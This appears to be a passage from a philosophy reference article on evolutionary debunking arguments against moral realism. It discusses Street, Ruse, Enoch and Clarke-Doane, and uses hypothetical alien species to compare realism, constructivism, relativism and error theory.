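Some realists answer Street with a third-factor reply, in which they point to something that helps explain both why we hold our moral beliefs and why those beliefs are true. For David Enoch, that factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help us survive, so those beliefs tend to lead us toward something good, and their rough match with moral truth is no coincidence. Knut Olav Skarsaune replies similarly, but starts by assuming that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad.

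Street objects that third-factor replies assume the kind of moral belief in question. Hopster also objects that very different moralities can promote survival. Cheating can help people survive, and killing surplus males saves a beehive's winter stores. Evolution could therefore have given us a morality that promoted survival but was badly wrong in other ways. Third-factor replies may weaken Street's dilemma, but they do not rule out the contingency Ruse describes.

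A common reply to Ruse appeals to constraints on which species could evolve a morality. If Jeffrey Schloss is right that only a species much like ours could have one, intelligent bees with a sacred duty to kill may be biologically impossible, and premise 2 may be false. But Hopster points out that these constraints would themselves be a strong evolutionary influence on our values, which would support Street's premise. A realist who appeals to them still has to explain why they should lead to moral truth.

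In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane draws a more comforting conclusion from inevitability. If evolution was bound to give us our basic moral beliefs, we could not easily have had different ones. Many philosophers think basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been false. So if our basic moral beliefs are true, they are also safe, meaning we could not easily have had false ones. Clarke-Doane suggests that evidence may undermine a whole class of beliefs only by making us doubt that they are safe, or that we would have given them up if they had been false. He leaves open whether this principle is correct, but if it is, Street's dilemma has little force unless evolution could easily have given us different moral beliefs.

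Showing that our values were inevitable would not be enough to answer Street, as the example of a hypnotist suggests. Suppose a hypnotist was always going to make someone believe a mathematical statement that she could not prove. If the statement is true, it could not have been false, and she could not easily have believed otherwise, so her belief is safe, in the sense that she could not easily have been wrong. She should still doubt it once she learns about the hypnotist.

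Clarke-Doane's comparison between morality and mathematics gives realists more help. Debunkers often say that evolution supports arithmetic, because an ancestor who saw one lion on the left and another on the right needed to know that 1 + 1 = 2. Clarke-Doane replies that the presence of two lions mattered, and that this follows by logic from there being one on each side, without requiring any truths about numbers as such. Evolution could then have given us our arithmetical beliefs whether or not those truths existed. If this sort of explanation undermines morality, it should undermine arithmetic too, and few people would accept that.

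This is a serious problem for Street, but it affects Ruse less. Aliens who miscounted predators would be less likely to survive, so we can expect most intelligent species to agree with us about small sums, but there is no similar general reason for them to agree with us about whether killing brothers is wrong. Contingency may therefore give us a reason to doubt some moral beliefs but not arithmetic.

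### Meeting a species with opposed values

Suppose humans and hive-dwellers have corrected each other's factual mistakes, but humans still say it is wrong to kill the hive's surplus males, and the workers still say it is right. What each side should conclude from this disagreement depends on what moral claims are about.

| View | What makes a moral claim true | Who is right about the killings? |
|---|---|---|
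| Moral realism | Facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels | At most one side, and it could be the hive-dwellers |
| Constructivism, in Street's version | What follows from the values of the person judging, once they have corrected their mistakes | Possibly both, each about what it has reason to do |
| Relativism | The moral standards of a particular group | Humans by human standards, and hive-dwellers by the hive's |
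| Error theory | Nothing, because moral claims require independent facts that do not exist | Neither |

Debunking arguments threaten moral realists most, because realists accept that a whole species' values could be wrong. If another species' values differed from ours, realists would not have to assume that humans were right. Some would look for arguments that could persuade either species, and others might conclude that neither can know which values are correct.

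For a constructivist like Street, learning where our values came from does not threaten them in the same way, because they do not have to match anything independent of us. Street would have to accept that hive-dwellers with fully coherent values had good reason to go on killing, as with the coherent Caligula. A Kantian constructivist could disagree, because Kantians think some values follow simply from being a rational agent.

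Relativists judge right and wrong by a group's standards, so a hive-dweller who broke her hive's rule after careful thought could still be wrong by the hive's standards. Relativism explains how two species could disagree without either being mistaken, but it has more trouble explaining why they seem to disagree, since "wrong by human standards" and "right by the hive's standards" can both be true. It also leaves open which standards a human visitor should act on.

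Ruse's description of morality as "a collective illusion foisted upon us by our genes" is close to error theory. An error theorist would say that humans who think the killings objectively wrong and hive-dwellers who think them a duty are both mistaken. She could still try to save the males because she cared about them, but she could not claim that saving them was objectively right.

### What agreement and disagreement would show

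If humans and hive-dwellers eventually came to share the same values, their agreement could have an ordinary cause, though realists might say that both had discovered the truth. Species that trade with each other, for example, have reason to value keeping promises. Similarly, humans and honeybees both like sugar because it is a good source of energy for both species, and this does not show that sugar is delicious independently of anyone's tastes.

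Cofnas offers other explanations for the liberal trend that Huemer takes as evidence of moral discovery. Cofnas argues that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and that prosperous societies with less violence make it easier to empathize with others. Neither process has to track moral truth. He concludes that convergence on liberal values does not in itself support realism or its rivals.

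If humans and reefkeepers agreed about returning favours, this would be only weak evidence that intelligent species can discover independent moral truths, because both species benefit from exchange anyway. Suppose we start with even odds that intelligent species can discover such truths, and that the chance of this agreement is 80 per cent if they can and 70 per cent if they cannot. Finding that the two species agree would then raise the probability only from 50 to 53 per cent. Agreement on some other moral questions would be better evidence.

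Agreement that it is wrong to eat drifting larvae would be more surprising, because reefkeepers have little to gain from sparing them. If the chance of agreement were 50 per cent with moral discovery and 5 per cent without it, finding that reefkeepers had reached this view separately would raise the probability of moral discovery from 50 to 91 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the result would not prove realism, because both species might have generalised from concern for their neighbours without discovering any independent truth.

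Disagreement would not refute realism either. Everyone on Earth was once wrong about the planet's age, and a whole species could be wrong about morality. Realists who expect careful reasoners to converge, as Parfit did, would have more to explain than those who think moral truth may be impossible to find. But all realists would have to explain why the other species had missed the truth and ours had not. If the hive-dwellers reasoned as well as we do and still approved of the killings, a realist could still believe there was a fact about who was right, but would have less reason to be sure it was us.
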